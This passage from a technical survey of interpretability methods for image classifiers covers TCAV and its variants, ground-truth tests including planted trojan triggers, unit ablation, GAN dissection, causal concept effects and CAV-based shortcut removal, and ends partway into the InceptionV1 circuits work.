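Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the linear classifier with one that judges an image by how close its activations are to those of the examples. The concept can then have a curved boundary or occupy several separate regions. Their score for a class is the share of its images whose activations fall inside the concept's boundaries. In the example, the score would be 1 for zebras and tigers and 0 for lions and cows. They report that their scores agree better with human annotations than TCAV scores do.

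However, this score no longer uses the gradient of the class score. It shows that the network's activations for zebras resemble those for other striped things, but not that making an image more striped would raise the zebra score. Agreement with human annotations can't settle this, because people label whether an animal has stripes, not whether the network relies on them. *Concept Gradient* (2022) still measures sensitivity, but represents the concept as a function that can be nonlinear, so the direction that increases the concept can differ from one image to the next.

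## Tests in which the right answer was known in advance

Nobody can check an explanation of an ordinary network against the truth, so even a plausible TCAV score, such as the one for stripes in zebras, may be wrong. A surprising score could come from either a bias in the network or a flaw in the method.

Researchers can test a method by designing a dataset, or damaging a network on purpose, so that they know what the output depends on. They then check whether the method finds it. Pahde's team did this with timestamps and artificial birds. Other researchers have used captions, coloured shapes and hidden faults.

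### Captions in photographs

Kim and colleagues trained four networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in photographs with a caption written at the bottom. For one network, the caption always named the right class. For the others, they replaced some or all of the captions with random words, such as "rabbit".

Each network could learn to rely on the object, the caption or both. Kim's team tested each one on photographs without captions, where its accuracy would stay high if it had learned to use the object and fall if it had relied on the caption. They then computed TCAV scores for both concepts. They made the object CAVs from photographs of each class and the caption CAVs from images in which they had shuffled every pixel outside the caption.

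All four networks recognised cabs mainly by the object, and the TCAV scores were consistent with this. For cucumbers, the networks varied in how much they relied on the object. Those trained with noisier captions were more accurate on images without captions, and their TCAV scores for the object were also higher. This is better evidence than the zebra result, because the TCAV scores had to match a difference between networks that the researchers had measured separately.

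The ground truth in this test is only approximate, because accuracy on images without captions shows whether a network can classify them without that help, but not how much a caption affects its output when one is present. The task also suited TCAV because shuffling the pixels gave clean examples of a caption with no object, whereas a doctor can't photograph irregular blood vessels without the skin around them.

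Kim's team used the same networks to test saliency maps, which mark the pixels of a photograph that most affect the class score. Fifty people looked at maps from two of the networks, one trained with correct captions and the other with random ones. In each of six tasks, they saw four photographs with their maps and rated how important the object and the caption were to the network, each on a ten-point scale. They identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. The study shows that saliency maps are a poor guide to which concept matters more to a network, but not that people would have done better with TCAV, because nobody in the study saw TCAV scores.

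### A dataset of coloured shapes

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) built a dataset called Elements to study CAVs. Each image contains four shapes, each with a colour and a texture. The classes are combinations such as "striped triangles" or "solid red squares", and an image belongs to every class whose combination appears in it. There is a class for every combination of two or three properties, so a network can only get nearly all of them right if it uses colour, shape and texture correctly. Their network reached 99.98% accuracy on new images, so the researchers knew which concepts each class should depend on.

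### The same concept in different layers

An analyst who computes a CAV for stripes in two layers may expect both to stand for the same thing. Nicolson and colleagues call two CAVs consistent across layers if adding either of them has the same effect on the rest of the network. Let f be the part of the network that turns the activations a1 of the earlier layer into the activations a2 of the later one. The CAVs v1 and v2 are consistent if, for every input:

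```
f(a1 + v1)  =  a2 + v2
```

A single ReLU is enough to prevent this. Suppose v1 adds 1 to a unit just before the ReLU:

| Before ReLU | With 1 added | ReLU of the original | ReLU with 1 added | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −3 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The later layer would need a step of 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on the image, so no fixed v2 can match v1. For smooth functions, Nicolson and colleagues proved that consistent vectors can exist only if f has this form:

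```
f(a)  =  M a + b + g(a)

M = a fixed matrix, not zero      b = a constant
g = a function that repeats every time a moves by v1
```

If f is linear, g is a constant, and v2 is v1 multiplied by M. Otherwise, the network would have to learn a periodic function whose period is exactly the CAV, which the researchers consider unlikely.

Exact consistency between layers is a strict requirement because it has to hold for every input. In a ResNet trained on ImageNet, the ordinary CAVs for stripes in two layers matched each other better than random vectors did, but even a vector optimised to match did not match exactly.

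Someone using TCAV may get opposite answers from two layers. In Elements, the score for crosses in the class "solid red squares" indicated a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next. A cross is not a square, so its score should have been low or insignificant in every layer. The classifiers for shapes were more than 93% accurate in every layer tested, so a user could not have detected the problem from their accuracy. In the ResNet, stripes raised the scores for tigers and leopards in a layer near the output, while results from earlier layers suggested that the network was not sensitive to stripes at all.

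Nicolson and colleagues suspect that different layers represent different aspects of a concept. When they optimised images to activate CAVs for "car", the images for earlier layers showed box-like shapes and those for later layers showed recognisable sections of cars.

To see how often layers disagree, they compared each TCAV score with the average score of CAVs learned from random images, which is usually close to 0.5:

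```
consistency score  =  | 2 × (share of layers above the random average) - 1 |
```

The result is 1 if all layers fall on the same side and 0 if they split evenly. The mean was 0.841 on Elements and 0.868 for 16 concepts and six classes in the ResNet, so on average about 92% or 93% of layers agreed on the direction of the effect. If a coin toss decided the direction in each of the eight ResNet layers tested, the mean would be about 0.27. Still, 23% of the scores on Elements and 14% of those on the ResNet were 0.5 or lower, which means that at least a quarter of the layers showed the opposite effect from the rest.

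Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers. This exposes contradictions between layers, but layers that agree can still all be wrong because their CAVs come from the same concept images.

### Where the concept appears

A CAV is spatially dependent if it responds more strongly to a concept in one part of the image than in another. This can happen because the classifier learns separate weights for each position. To show this dependence, Nicolson and colleagues calculate the length of the CAV's weight vector at each position. In a layer with two units, a position with weights (3, 4) has a length of 5, while one with weights (0.3, 0.4) has a length of 0.5 and usually affects the TCAV score much less.

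When the concept images showed stripes only on the left, the lengths were large on the left and close to zero on the right. An analyst whose photographs happen to show the concept in one place may therefore get a CAV for "stripes on the left" and label it "stripes".

The researchers also used this property to study a network they had trained on classes that depend on position, such as "striped triangles on the left". The CAV for stripes on the left had a high score for this class, while the score for stripes on the right was often no different from that of random CAVs, so TCAV detected the dependence that the researchers had built in. In a vision transformer, scores also varied with position, though less.

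### Red triangles

A CAV for one concept is entangled with another if it also separates images with and without that other concept. Nicolson and colleagues tested this by changing how often red and triangles occurred together. In one version of Elements, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely, and the CAVs for red and triangle showed no positive similarity. In another, only triangles could be red, though they could also have other colours, and the two CAVs became slightly similar. When all triangles and no other shapes were red, the two CAVs were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept.

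In the version where only triangles could be red, red had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", even though that class depends only on texture and shape. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the network probably did not use red, and that red scored high because its CAV overlapped with the CAV for triangles.

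The lack of errors does not settle this. In that dataset, anything red is a triangle, so a network could treat red as extra evidence for a triangle and still get every image right. It would misclassify a red striped square, but the dataset has none. TCAV's result that red raised the network's score for triangles may be correct, and testing the network on red striped squares would help to check it. In either case, an analyst would be wrong to conclude from TCAV's result that the network needs red to recognise a striped triangle.

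Entanglement can also be negative. In the simplest version of Elements, where a shape can be red, green or blue, the CAV for red pointed partly away from the CAVs for green and blue, so it stood for "red, not green and not blue". The effect was weaker with six colours, and Nicolson and colleagues doubt that photographs would show such neat groups.

Their last example was a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. CAVs for medical concepts such as irregular streaks separated the concept images from random ones with an accuracy of only 50% to 65%. When the researchers replaced the random images with images labelled as lacking the concept, accuracy rose to between 60% and 75%. But the CAVs for regular and irregular versions of the same feature were then often more similar to each other than to the CAVs for any other concept, probably because they shared their comparison images. Nicolson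 and colleagues therefore trusted neither set. Both sets still gave irregular features high TCAV scores for melanoma, as a doctor would expect, so an analyst who looked only at the scores would probably have accepted them.

The choice of images is also a security weakness. Brown and Kvinge (2022) showed in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* that someone can manipulate the scores by subtly altering the concept images.

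### Separating correlated concepts

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) attributes such errors to testing concepts one at a time. Suppose a person's sex explains half of the variation in a layer's activations, and the layer contains no other information about income. If sex and income have a correlation of 0.6 among the people tested, income tested alone will appear to explain 0.6² × 50% = 18% of the variation.

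ICON analyses all the concepts together, along with the correct answers to the network's task. It finds the weighted mix of concepts and the weighted mix of activations that vary together most strongly, removes them and repeats the search. For each pair of mixes, it then adds the concepts one at a time, starting with the one with the largest weight, and attributes to each only the variation that the earlier ones did not explain. In the example, it attributes 50% of the variation to sex and none to income, and leaves 50% unexplained.

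The rule assigns any shared variation to the concept with the largest weight. If a network used both sex and income, ICON would therefore tend to understate the role of income. The rule reduces false alarms but may miss concepts that the network uses.

Rane and colleagues tested ICON on simulated pictures made of simple shapes. Of 100 concepts, only 15 affected the pictures, and another 60 were correlated with one of those 15. The researchers trained 90 networks to predict an outcome from the pictures and worked out how much of each layer's variation came from each concept. They measured error on a scale from 0 (exactly right) to 1 (completely wrong). In the two hidden layers tested, ICON had errors of 0.34 and 0.22, and the best of seven other methods had 0.52 and 0.39. For the network's final score, an ordinary regression measure had a slightly lower error than ICON (0.14 against 0.15).

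This comparison favours ICON because ICON measures importance as a share of variation, which is also how the true importance was defined. Probes and TCAV use other scales, and Rane and colleagues acknowledge that this difference causes part of the error measured for those methods. The importance given to irrelevant concepts is more informative. As the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, that importance grew at least eightfold with linear probes and by at most a fifth with ICON.

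In another test, the researchers added the dark outline of a microscope lens to photographs of skin and trained networks on them. As the outline appeared with melanoma more often in the training photographs, ICON's score for it in the final layer rose from almost 0% to 43%. The researchers also examined a network trained without the outline. When they raised the correlation between the outline and melanoma in the test photographs from 0.30 to 0.94, ICON's score stayed below 1% in the last two layers, while the probe's score rose to as much as 12%, although the network had not changed.

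TCAV also gave the outline a high score in this network, whether the CAV came from a classifier or from the difference of means. Rane and colleagues count this as an error because the network can't have learned the outline as a shortcut. But a network can react to a dark ring it has never seen, for example because the ring resembles the edge of a dark mole. TCAV measures how the class score would respond to a change, while ICON measures how much of the existing variation is associated with a concept, so the two can differ without either being wrong. This doesn't explain the probe's error, because its score followed the test photographs rather than the network.

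### Finding hidden faults

All these tests tell the analyst which concepts to consider. Someone looking for an unknown fault has no such list. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, therefore planted 12 faults, known as trojans, in a ResNet and tested whether people could identify them. They retrained the network on ImageNet with a small share of altered or wrongly labelled photographs, so that a particular trigger led to a particular wrong answer:

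| Trigger | Example | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the photograph | Smiley face → "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style applied to the whole photograph | Jaguar → "vizsla", a breed of dog | 82–100% |
| Object in the scene | Fork → "cicada" | 31–43% |

The researchers then used nine tools that synthesise images or search for patches. Some were versions of feature visualization, and others were designed to find inputs that fool a network. For each tool, 100 people saw its images for every fault and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine tools together.

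Guessing would find the trigger 12.5% of the time. With the best method, people found it 49% of the time, according to *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024), a report on a later contest with the same network. Three tools that look for ways to fool the network were among the best. Showing all the images together worked slightly better than any single tool, but the difference was not statistically significant. No tool helped people find the style triggers.

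Feature visualization's results depended on how the program drew the image. The Fourier method that Olah's team had used was among the worst, and the researchers saw no convincing sign that it worked. When a small network generated the image, visualizing the output unit for the wrong answer was among the best methods. Visualizing units inside the network being tested that strongly raised the score for the wrong answer was less effective. Casper and colleagues think this is because several units together recognise a trigger and each unit also responds to unrelated things.

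Optimised images can also fail to reveal faults. An image that maximises the score for "bullfrog" will tend to show a bullfrog, because the network has learned far more about bullfrogs than about the smiley face. One team in the contest found that ordinary features of a class tended to hide the trigger, and changed its method to reduce the problem.

Saliency maps did poorly again, even though the photographs already contained the patch. Casper and colleagues tested 16 methods by comparing each map with the patch's true position. Most did little better, if at all, than a program that simply marks edges. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the photograph and records how the output changes, was consistently better.

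### Concept vectors from text

The contest also included four secret faults, triggered by a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five teams identified all four. One, which also beat the earlier record of 49%, trained an image generator to produce patches that fool the network. The other used a version of TCAV that needs no concept images.

Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024) describe this version in *TextCAVs*. CLIP, the model trained on images and captions, represents texts and images in the same space. The researchers run ordinary images through both CLIP and the network under study, and learn a linear map from CLIP's representations to the network's activations. They put a word such as "spoon" through CLIP and the map, and use the result as a CAV. An analyst can test thousands of words this way and rank them by how strongly they affect a class. To find planted faults automatically,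 the researchers compared the faulty network's ranking with a normal ImageNet network's and looked for words that mattered only to the faulty one.

They also planted a more realistic fault in a network that reads chest X-rays. They removed from the training data every patient who had a collapsed lung but no medical device such as a tube or pacemaker. All the remaining patients with a collapsed lung had a device, which the network could use as a shortcut. The researchers then ranked 5,000 sentences from radiologists' reports by their effect on the score for a collapsed lung. In the biased network, 44 of the top 50 sentences mentioned devices and two related to collapsed lungs. In a network trained on the full data, 13 mentioned devices and 28 related to collapsed lungs.

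The difference is large, but the 13 sentences in the normal network are hard to interpret. Real patients with a collapsed lung often have tubes, so that network may have learned a weaker form of the same shortcut. The map from CLIP may also be inaccurate, or the gradients noisy. An analyst without a normal network for comparison would face this uncertainty about every sentence on the list.

### How closely planted faults resemble real ones

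Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones because, as Casper and colleagues note, the training that plants them tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the wrong answer. Their participants also chose from eight options, one of which was always right. The object triggers are the most realistic, since they required only wrong labels on ordinary photographs and worked less than half the time. Casper and colleagues describe the benchmark as a basic sanity check.

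Failing such a test is therefore more informative than passing it. If a tool can't reveal a smiley face that works 96% of the time, it is unlikely to reveal a subtler fault of the same kind. The tool may still be useful for something this benchmark does not measure, such as understanding how a healthy network recognises bullfrogs.

Elements has a different limitation in that its concepts are few and clear-cut, and researchers can separate or combine them at will. In photographs, concepts overlap and nobody has a full list of them. Contradictions between layers also appeared in a ResNet trained on photographs, so they aren't caused only by the artificial data. The evidence that entanglement distorts TCAV scores comes mainly from Elements, although the melanoma network shows that CAVs for real concepts can overlap in ways that make no medical sense.

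Some findings on real data can be checked even without a planted answer. Rane and colleagues studied a network that tried to identify binge drinkers from brain scans. Its accuracy was 60.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe pointed to sex, body mass index and several other concepts, while ICON pointed mainly to sex. The researchers then retrained the network on a selection of people in which sex and binge drinking were unrelated, and accuracy fell to 53.3%. This supports ICON's result, though part of the drop may be due to the smaller number of scans.

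## Switching units and concepts off or on

If a probe can detect "snow" in a layer's activations, the layer contains information about snow. If snow also has a high TCAV score, a small step along the snow direction would usually raise the class score. Neither result shows that the network relies on snow, meaning that its answers would change without it. To test that, researchers have to remove or add the concept and compare the outputs.

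Suppose two units each output 1 for a snowy photograph and 0 for any other, and the score for "ski resort" is their sum, capped at 1:

```
                     unit A   unit B   sum    score
snowy photograph       1        1      2        1
A raised by 0.1        1.1      1      2.1      1
A set to zero          0        1      1        1
both set to zero       0        0      0        0
```

The score depends entirely on snow, which is easy to read from either unit. Taking a small step in the activations or removing only unit A doesn't change the score, so only removing both units reveals this dependence.

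Removing a unit in this way is called ablation. Researchers fix the unit at a neutral value, usually zero, and measure how much worse the network performs. As the table shows, ablation can understate a unit's importance when another unit does the same job. It can also overstate the unit's importance, because later layers may never have received the fixed value in training, and the drop in performance may come from that unfamiliar input.

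Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared two values for switching units off in networks trained on small photographs. Setting units to their average activation did significantly more damage than setting them to zero. This may be because ReLUs output zero so often that later layers were trained largely on that input, while a unit that usually outputs zero and occasionally a large value may rarely output its average.

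### Do selective units matter?

Morcos and colleagues wanted to know whether the units that look most meaningful are also the most important. They measured how strongly each unit prefers one class:

```
               highest class average - average for all other classes
selectivity =  -----------------------------------------------------
               highest class average + average for all other classes
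```

A unit whose average activation is 3 for waterfalls and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. Selectivity is 0 if a unit responds equally to all classes and 1 if it responds to only one.

They then removed units one at a time from three kinds of network and recorded how much the error on new images rose. In a small network for handwritten digits, selectivity and importance were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In an 11-layer convolutional network for small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, removing selective units raised the error no more than removing others.

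Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods based on highly selective units, including feature visualization, may be misleading. They added that they had measured selectivity for classes, not features. This limitation is important because a unit that responds only to wheels would have low class selectivity if many classes of vehicle activated it.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment but also looked at each class separately. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of place, removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points.

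The two results are compatible because, with 365 classes of equal size, a loss of 50 percentage points in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 50 / 365 = 0.14 points, and small gains in other classes can cancel even that. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its effect on overall accuracy. But removing a more selective unit tended to cause a larger drop in accuracy for the class most affected. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy in at least one class by over 10 points.

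Some of these losses must be due to chance, since the largest of 365 changes will look big even if all of them are noise. Zhou's team therefore removed random directions from the same layer and recorded the largest loss in the same way. These losses were smaller than those from removing units, which supports the idea that the unit axes are special in these networks.

The labels from network dissection also help predict a unit's effects. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which class's accuracy would fall most when a unit was removed, based on the unit's overlap with each labelled concept. On units from two networks that were not used in its training, the classifier was right 38.67% of the time, far more often than random guessing among 365 classes would be. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2019 paper, also found that some units mattered to most classes,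 some only to particular classes, and some to none.

Training also affects how much a single unit matters. Zhou's team trained a network with dropout, switching off a random half of the last convolutional layer's units at each training step. The network learned to spread information about each class over many units, so removing any one of them did little harm. Units in the layer below became individually more important, apparently to compensate.

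### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation shows what a finished network loses, but it can't show whether the network needed selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training. They added average selectivity to the quantity that training minimises:

```
loss = classification loss - α × average selectivity
```

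A negative α discourages selective units and a positive α encourages them. With α at −1, a ResNet trained on a reduced version of ImageNet had an average selectivity of 0.22 instead of 0.35, and its accuracy rose from 51.57% to 53.60%. At −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training. Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest setting tested, and at α = 5 accuracy was only about 25%.

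The network might have avoided the penalty by moving its selectivity from single units to combinations of units. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the combinations with the highest class selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the network had not simply moved its selectivity to combinations. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed, so class information was still available in some combinations of units there, though less so in single units.

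These results are compatible with Zhou's, because one network can rely on its bed unit to recognise bedrooms even if another, trained differently, manages without one. But the results do show that a network doesn't need selective units to classify well. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) suggests that studying the class selectivity of single neurons may even be misleading. That claim is too strong if it extends to selectivity for features such as wheels or fur, which these experiments did not measure. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) also found some evidence that class selectivity is important for learning during the first passes through the data.

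### The units behind one class

If several units contribute to the same task, it makes sense to remove them together. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, did this with a VGG network trained on the same 365 kinds of place. For each class, they ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced accuracy for that class on the training photographs. They then removed groups of units and measured the effect on new photographs, so that units ranked highly by chance would not inflate the result.

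The four most important units for "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Bau's team had ranked the units without using these labels, so the match with what one sees at a ski resort is real evidence that the labels mean something. Here is how well the network could tell ski resorts from other places, where guessing gives 50%:

| Units removed | Ski resort against the rest | All 365 classes |
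|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern held for the other classes. Removing a class's 20 most important units reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. Such a small drop after removing 96% of the layer is surprising, because later layers can hardly have received such activations in training.

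Bau and colleagues also found that units important to many classes tended to match a labelled concept best. A snow or tree unit is useful for recognising several kinds of place, so it may be meaningful and important but only moderately class-selective, and a search for highly class-selective units would miss it.

They also altered photographs imperceptibly to make the network misclassify them. When the network misclassified an altered photograph of a ski resort as a bedroom, its units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, and its units for beds, heads and sofas became active in places where there were none. Across 1,000 altered photographs, the units whose activity changed most were those they had identified by ablation as important for the correct class or the false one.

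### Removing trees from generated images

Switching units off or on had the clearest effects in networks that make images. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into a picture, and a second network, which learns to tell the generator's pictures from real photographs. Bau, Zhu and colleagues studied generators that had learned to make pictures of churches, kitchens, bedrooms and other scenes in *GAN Dissection* (2018).

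They first looked for units whose active regions matched an object in the finished picture, as network dissection does for classifiers. They then forced sets of units off, by setting them to zero, or on, by setting them to a fixed high value. An existing vision model measured how much of the picture the object covered:

```
effect of a set of units on trees
    =  average tree area with the units forced on
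     - average tree area with the units forced off
```

There are far too many possible sets of 20 units to test them all, so the researchers gave every unit a setting between 0 (leave alone) and 1 (force fully). They adjusted all the settings together to increase the effect, and penalised large settings to keep the set small. Switching off the units chosen this way removed more trees than switching off the units that overlapped best with trees, so the units that best match a concept do not always have the largest effect on it.

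Even so, choosing units by overlap worked fairly well. In the 2020 paper, removing the 20 units that best matched trees cut the tree area in generated church scenes by 53.3%. Buildings stayed as they were, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them.

Some objects were harder to remove. In conference rooms, switching off 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows, but tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. Windows were as hard to remove from bedrooms as chairs were from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator has learned to treat these objects as essential to the scene, though they did not test this.

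Whether an object could be added depended on the surroundings. Switching on 20 door units put a door of a suitable size and style in a building, and worked especially well where there was already a window. In the sky or on a tree, the same units produced nothing. The later layers evidently use the context, so "door unit" describes what the unit does only in some places.

The team also switched units off to make generated images more realistic. In about ten minutes, a person could pick out 20 of a layer's 512 units that were most active on pictures with visible flaws. Switching these off reduced a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17.

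Generators give clearer results than classifiers. A tree unit in a classifier responds to a tree already in a photograph, and switching the unit off can only change the class scores. Researchers then have to work out which scores ought to change. In a generator, the unit is active before the picture exists, so they can see whether switching it off makes the trees disappear and whether anything else disappears too. A generator also has to represent everything it draws, whereas a classifier can ignore much of a photograph. For example, a classifier may recognise a ski resort from the mountains when it can't detect the snow.

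Generators still have redundant units. One unit in the kitchen generator tended to be active when the picture contained a large window, but many pictures had large windows when the unit was inactive. The vision model that measured the objects also makes mistakes, so figures such as 53.3% are approximate.

### Changing the concept in the image

Another way to test reliance is to leave the network alone and change the image. The network then computes its own activations, so nobody has to choose a neutral value. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept as:

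```
CaCE  =  average output when the concept is made present
       - average output when the concept is made absent
```

Switching a concept off or on in an image requires keeping everything else in the image the same. Comparing photographs that contain the concept with photographs that don't is a different test. If bicycles usually appear near cars, for example, photographs with cars will get higher bicycle scores even if the network ignores cars.

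Goyal's team, which included Been Kim, who also worked on TCAV, tested this by training a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. Each picture showed a single red or green bar. In one dataset, 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical ones were red. The network still learned to ignore colour, so recolouring a bar did not change its answer. Colour therefore had zero causal effect, but its TCAV score was 1.0.

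They made more datasets of bars, and others in which they pasted an object into photographs of bathrooms and showers. Because they controlled the images, they could calculate the true effect:

| Concept | Share in each class | True effect | Estimated effect | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bar | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| Red bar | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.96 |
| Red bar | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
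| Pasted object | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| Pasted object | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.94 |
| Pasted object | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

The comparison is slightly unfair because a TCAV score doesn't measure the size of an effect. But it would have been wrong to conclude from the score of 0.76 that the network used colour.

The estimates in the table come from a generative model that takes the class and the concept as inputs. It can produce pairs of images that differ only in the concept. This is necessary for ordinary photographs because nobody can photograph the same doctor as both a man and a woman. A variant that alters a real image did worse on the bars, with an estimate of 0.30 when the true effect was 0.58.

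This approach is weak because the generative model learns from the same biased data. If cars and bicycles appear together, it may add a car whenever it adds a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues suggest checking that changing the class itself has a large effect and that changing a meaningless label has almost none. Their model passed both checks on coloured digits, though they point out that passing doesn't prove an estimate correct. Even a perfect estimate would not show which units or layers produce the effect.

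### Removing a shortcut

If a CAV captures a shortcut, such as a watermark that mostly appears with one class, removing that direction from the activations should stop the network from using it. One method, Projective Class Artifact Compensation (P-ClArC), moves every image along the CAV until it has the value typical of images without the shortcut:

```
corrected a  =  a - (v · a - v · z) v

a = activations     v = the CAV, with length 1
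z = average activations of images without the shortcut
```

Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8), an image has activations (3, 1), and the typical clean value of v · z is 1. The image's own value is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6, which is 1.6 too high. Subtracting 1.6 × (0.6, 0.8) gives (2.04, −0.28). The value along v is now 1, as intended, but the second activation is negative, which a ReLU never outputs. Projection, like ablation, can therefore create unfamiliar activations. It also removes anything useful along v.

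A related method, Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), retrains the network with a penalty instead of editing its activations. The penalty is the square of the sensitivity that TCAV measures, so the network learns to respond less to small changes in activations along the CAV.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested both under hard conditions. They used nine versions of five datasets. All but one had only 1,000 images for training and validation, and the shortcut was so closely tied to the class that the smallest groups had eight training images and two validation images. For example, a bold watermark might appear on 98% of the smiling faces and 2% of the others. The researchers measured accuracy separately for each combination of class and shortcut and averaged the results, so a network that used only the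 watermark would get about 50%. These are six of the nine results:

| Task and shortcut | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background | 51.1% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling; watermark | 51.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair; gender | 72.7% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital's colour tint | 55.3% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
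| The same, tint uneven in one class only | 75.4% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles; size | 72.5% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

CFKD, which Bender helped to develop, generates altered images that change the network's answer, asks a teacher whether the class has really changed, and retrains the network on the images whose class has not changed. It does not use CAVs. Accuracy averaged over all nine versions was 64.7% before correction, 75.2% with P-ClArC, 78.9% with RR-ClArC and 84.1% with CFKD. Two established methods that use no interpretability tools reached 68.8% and 71.3%. CFKD had the advantage of a teacher that was trained on unbiased data and stood in for a human expert.

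The CAV methods therefore help, but least with gender, the most complex of the shortcuts. This is some evidence that the CAVs captured part of what the networks relied on. It isn't conclusive, because the researchers also retrained the networks after the projection and chose the version that did best across the groups, and both steps could have improved accuracy without the CAV.

A bigger practical problem is that someone has to know which images contain the shortcut before they can compute the CAV. Delzer and Bender tried to identify these images automatically by grouping images according to which parts had influenced the network's answer. For four of the nine versions, they got no usable labels, even after much manual work. They did get labels for the follicles, but about a third of the labels for one of the small groups were wrong. With these labels, RR-ClArC reached only 68.8%, worse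 than the uncorrected network.

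## Reading algorithms from the weights of InceptionV1

Switching off a snow unit can show that a network relies on it to recognise ski resorts, but not how the network detects snow, which is determined by its weights. If researchers know what the units in two neighbouring layers respond to, they may be able to read the weights connecting those layers as steps in an algorithm. Chris Olah began trying this on InceptionV1 in 2018, and his team at OpenAI published the results in 2020 and 2021 in a series of articles called the Circuits thread.

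### Three claims

The opening article, *Zoom In*, makes three claims about neural networks:

1. Features are the basic units of a network. They correspond to directions, often to single units, and researchers can study them rigorously.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also study and understand.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. This is the universality claim.

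Olah and colleagues called these claims speculative and compared them with three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the last of which was badly wrong. They thought it useful to state a strong claim clearly even if it might turn out false. If universality failed, circuits research could continue, but researchers would have to start again with each new network.

To support the first claim, they chose units that detect curves. Nearly everyone accepts that networks have edge detectors, while many researchers doubted that they have real detectors for ears or faces. Curves fall somewhere in between. The team gave seven arguments that these units detect curves:

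| Argument | Finding |
|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Optimised images for the units reliably show curves |
| Photographs | Strong activations go with curves at the unit's preferred angle, moderate ones with less perfect curves |
| Drawn images | The units respond to drawn curves near their preferred angle, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners |
| Rotation | As a photograph turns, one unit's response fades and the next unit's rises |
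| Weights into the units | They amount to a procedure for detecting curves |
| Weights out of the units | The next layer uses the units to detect circles, spirals and other curved shapes |
| Hand-written copy | A network whose weights the researchers set themselves detects curves in a similar way |

Network dissection and TCAV each rely on a single score, so one flaw in the method can mislead. In the InceptionV1 analysis, a wrong interpretation would have to pass several different tests. These tests are not fully independent, because a researcher reading the weights into a unit has to know what the units below it respond to, and that knowledge comes from the same kinds of optimised images and photographs.

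### Unit 3b:379

The layer mixed3b has ten curve detectors. Each responds most strongly to curves at a different angle, with a radius of about 60 pixels. The team studied one of them, unit 379 (written 3b:379), most closely, because some experiments took a lot of manual work.

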